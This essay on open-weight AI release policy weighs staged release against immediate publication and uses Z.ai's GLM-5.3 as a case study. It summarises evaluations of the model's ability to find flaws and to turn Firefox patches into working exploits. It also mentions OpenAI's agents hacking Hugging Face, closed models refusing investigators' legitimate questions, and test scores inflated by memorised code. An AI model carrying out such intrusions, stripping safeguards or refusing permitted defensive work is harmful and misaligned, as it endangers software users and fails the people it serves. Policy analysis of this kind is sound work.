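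Developers can act faster than governments because they only have to withhold a model. But one developer's restraint achieves little if others release theirs, and Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. NTIA also thought that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries.

### What restriction costs

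Waiting for certainty would also do harm. NTIA argued that a ban in 2024 would have cut off much of the research needed to find out whether a ban was justified. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng as saying that licences for large models would "dramatically slow down innovation." Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules against open models would favour closed models at home and leave other countries to lead in open ones.

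Open models can help with security. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face's staff used an open model to analyse the attack after closed models' filters had blocked their questions, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* concludes that governments should allow open models by default, and restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures cannot reduce that risk. Seger and colleagues could accept much of this, as they would also publish most models. But they want the developer to investigate the risks before release, whereas the AI Frontiers article argues that restrictions require strong evidence. This difference matters most when a model is new and people know little about it.

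Seger, who now works at the Tony Blair Institute, still sees a strong case for openness. She told MIT Technology Review in 2026 that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power and to treat the technology as a public good. In 2023 she and her co-authors listed this benefit but doubted that published weights alone could deliver much of it. She may not have changed her mind about dangerous models, since she had already described the report to Filan as "very pro-open source in the vast majority of cases."

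### When waiting is worth the cost

Staged release is a compromise between publishing a model at once and never publishing it. A developer first gives access to a few vetted users, then widens access as evidence of safety comes in. In the version that Seger and colleagues describe, the developer offers progressively larger versions of the model through its own service, where it can watch how people use them. If it has to keep adding safeguards to stop abuse, it should not publish the weights, because those safeguards would not survive publication. If months pass without trouble, it can publish them. "Just open source slowly," Seger told Filan. She granted that this could not show what people might do with the weights ten years later.

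Delay also keeps a useful model from people who need it and lets competitors win customers. Suppose, as an invented example, that waiting three months loses 3 units of benefit, that a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm if published, and that the wait has a 50% chance of revealing a danger that exists. If there is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, waiting prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5 units of expected harm, which outweighs the 3 units of lost benefit. If the chance is 0.5%, waiting prevents only 2.5 units, so the developer should publish now.

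Waiting is better if the chance of danger is above 0.6%, but no existing test can tell a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance. Reasonable people who accept all the other numbers can therefore still disagree about a particular delay. If the possible harm is instead 10,000 units, waiting is better at any chance above 0.06%. This is why people who worry about extreme harms favour delay even when they think a model is almost certainly safe.

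The result also depends on how likely the developer is to discover the danger while waiting, and on what competitors do. If the wait has only a 10% chance of revealing the danger, it saves 1 unit at a 1% chance of danger and is not worthwhile, so a delay without serious testing achieves little. Suppose instead that another developer has a 50% chance of publishing an equally dangerous model anyway, and that a second such model would add no further harm. The 5 units saved then fall to 2.5, and waiting is no longer worthwhile for a developer who does it alone.

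## GLM-5.3, an open model with strong hacking ability

In August 2026, Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI, briefly tried staged release. It delayed publishing the weights of its new open-weight model, GLM-5.3, because the model was so good at hacking. The case is a better test of the argument for releasing current models than LLaMA was, because several people had said in advance what they feared from a model this strong.

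### The announcement and the two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It gave selected security partners access first and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after safety tests and more work on the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay. Later that month Z.ai released the model's 320 billion weights under a licence that permits almost any use, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

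Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai deliberately made GLM-5.3 good at hacking by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in real code. Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations, scored 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%.

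The two weeks could not achieve much, because the safeguards Z.ai described do not bind people who download the weights. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published model. Under the staged release that Seger and colleagues describe, a developer withholds the weights while it still has to add safeguards of this kind.

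Z.ai also announced the publication and the tests at the same time, which suggests that it did not expect the tests to change its decision. Delays of this length may be unrelated to safety. Florian Brand, who evaluates AI models, says in the podcast episode *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) that more and more developers keep a few weeks of exclusive access before they publish weights.

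### What outside testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

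Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that GLM-5.3 had similar strengths to Claude Mythos Preview and weak safeguards. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, saying it could build complete attacks on software by itself, and had given it only to selected defenders. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be chance. But by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is well behind the newer Mythos 5.

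Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheaper competitor, and restrictions on open models would help its business. However, CAISI and several other testers also found strong hacking skills, so the finding about the model's ability doesn't depend on Anthropic alone. The finding about safeguards matters less than it may seem, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are. NIST (2026), the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, had already made this point about Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2.

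Japan's AI Safety Institute nearly missed the model's ability. Its testers asked GLM-5.3 to write attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. They ran each attack and scored what it achieved from 0 to 16. GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 at first, below GLM-5.2. The testers found in the logs that the model had never submitted anything for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they corrected their software's settings, the average rose to 8.34, compared with 3.37 for GLM-5.2 and 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

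A developer who made the same mistake before a release could publish a dangerous model believing it was harmless. On 2 October, after testing GLM-5.2, the institute had reported that the ability to write advanced attacks had spread to open models only to a limited extent. Four weeks later, it published the GLM-5.3 result, which made that conclusion outdated. The institute cautioned that V8 alone lacks the other protections of a complete browser, and that the model may have seen published solutions to these known flaws during training.

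Irregular, a security company, tested longer attacks using 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Each required a model to plan and carry out several dependent stages across simulated networks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

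In another experiment, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model's memory of the original code from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the company examined. Someone looking for an undiscovered flaw has no clean copy of the code to compare with, so scores on tests like this probably overstate how well the model finds new flaws.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested GLM-5.3 on software in current use. Mozilla publishes the source code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that the model could identify the flaws from those fixes and build a working attack before the update arrived. It had a few simple tools and public information, and it worked without help after an initial instruction.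 It succeeded against all six Firefox versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). An attacker could have stolen files from anyone who visited the attacker's web page.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), a summary on a Russian Linux site, reports that the model took 12 to 48 hours and each time also found an unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, after Epoch reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed although Epoch spent about $100,000, so the result does not extend to every browser. The successful attacks are still the most worrying of these tests, because the targets were real and ordinary criminals could afford the computing.

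### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, the UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open models lagged behind frontier models in hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each, and tested them on longer attacks on simulated networks. One of the longer attacks took 32 steps, targeted a company network, and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

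On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On the long attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. It treated the long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and the simulated networks had no active defenders. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

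The British institute warned that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's test, and its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. Using Epoch's index of hacking tests, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag than CAISI did. By either estimate, defenders have only months after a closed model first gains an ability before anyone can download an open model that has it too.

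Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, but with longer and more varied training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on the Japanese test. When OpenAI retrained gpt-oss on hacking puzzles in 2025, the extra training barely helped, but GLM-5.3 shows that a later developer can get much more out of this kind of training. It also supports Seger and colleagues' concern about abilities that emerge after release. Anyone who judged GLM-5.2 harmless in June was assessing a model built on the same base as one that is much better at hacking. An ordinary criminal could hardly have done the additional training, but a well-funded government might have.

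### Lambert's case that an open Mythos would have been fine

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on 6 October that GLM-5.3 showed fears about Anthropic's Mythos were exaggerated. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Lambert reasoned that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos's level of ability and its weights had been public for over a month, yet little had visibly changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He expected there would have been more security incidents, but thought they would have sped up an existing trend rather than created a new kind of danger.

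This is the same inference that was drawn from LLaMA, but it concerns a far more capable model and a prediction specific enough to be proven wrong. However, a month is a short test. Even if the chance of disaster were 50% a year, a month would pass without one 94% of the time.

Another problem with the comparison to April is that defenders had several months to find and fix flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, the defenders who had it found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Publishing it in April would have given attackers the same ability on the same day as defenders. The quiet that Lambert observed may therefore be partly a result of holding Mythos back. Nobody can tell how large a part without knowing how many of the flaws had been fixed and how many attackers would have found.

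Lambert (2026) reconsidered his earlier essay on 30 October, after a wave of newly disclosed software flaws. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stood by it but admitted to being "nervous about it". He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He still expected people to muddle through by patching problems as they appear. He pointed out that Epoch's Firefox attack does no harm until somebody sets up a malicious page and gets people to visit it.

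### What the October flaws show

Some people called the wave "Black October". It included critical flaws in GitLab, where companies keep their code, and in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October, PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes for two flaws known as PHP2Shell.

The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits with OpenAI and Google models. The discovery is therefore not evidence against open weights, and it would presumably have happened even if Z.ai had never published GLM-5.3. A rise in disclosed flaws also partly reflects the work of defenders, since somebody has to report a flaw before anyone can fix it.

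Open models may matter more after a flaw is discovered. A capable reader can work out from a fix where the flaw was, and Epoch's test showed that GLM-5.3 can use that information before users have updated. As more fixes are published, attackers have more flaws to exploit. News of the PHP flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act before websites could update. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation. The events of October are therefore much stronger evidence for the predicted hard and costly period for defenders than for blaming open models for it.

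### Attacks traced to open models

Blanco noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, and apparently nobody had by early December either. At the end of October, hackers were suspected of stealing billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert mentions this but considers the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator because it has a long history of hacks.

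Attackers appear to be using open AI tools. In August, researchers at the security company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. But open-source agent software can run on a closed model, so this report alone does not show that the attack involved open weights. Japan's AI Safety Institute cites reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud systems they had hijacked, according to 日本時事新聞. These reports are clear evidence of misuse, but they do not show how much the models helped the attackers.

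No known attack has used GLM-5.3, but this is weak evidence that no attack has happened, because use of a downloaded model is as hard to trace as it was with LLaMA.

### What defenders gain

The clearest example of an open model helping a defender comes from Hugging Face, whose staff used GLM-5.2 to analyse the July intrusion after American closed models had refused. An investigator's questions about malicious code can look much like an attacker's, so a filter strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop investigators too. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, it did not have to persuade a supplier that its purpose was legitimate.

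This is better evidence for publishing GLM-5.2 than for GLM-5.3, since the weaker model was enough. Closed developers could also meet the need by giving vetted defenders access with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Z.ai objects that such programmes let a few companies decide who may defend themselves, and that small security teams and volunteer software projects need good tools too. It says its GLM models found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Price also matters to these groups, and AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the Claude models it compared.

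A Lawfare article goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argues that governments should focus less on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private-sector systems. Open models lag by only months, so the article may be right that bad actors will eventually get any particular ability. But securing systems takes time, and the flaws defenders found with Mythos Preview show what they can do with a few months' lead.

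### Which premise the case weakens

The argument's first premise is that current models add little to the harm people can already do, and GLM-5.3 makes that hard to defend for hacking. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low partly because they doubted that closed models were much safer. By August 2026, Anthropic was giving its strongest hacking model only to vetted organisations, while GLM-5.3 offered much of the same ability to everyone else. Skilled government hackers may have gained little from it, but less skilled criminals had more to gain. None of these tests measured how much, because the testers ran the model themselves instead of comparing people working with and without it.

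The second premise, that a capable model has been publicly available and no disaster has followed, still holds. It supports the argument more strongly than it did with LLaMA because GLM-5.3 is much more capable, but the record covers only about three months.

The case also does not refute the first premise outside hacking. The British institute warned against using its tests to draw conclusions about other abilities, and the assessments of GLM-5.3 don't show that it helps anyone make a biological weapon. Even within hacking, the testers demonstrated only file theft and intrusions into simulated networks. Those would be serious crimes in the real world, but nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 could take down a power grid.
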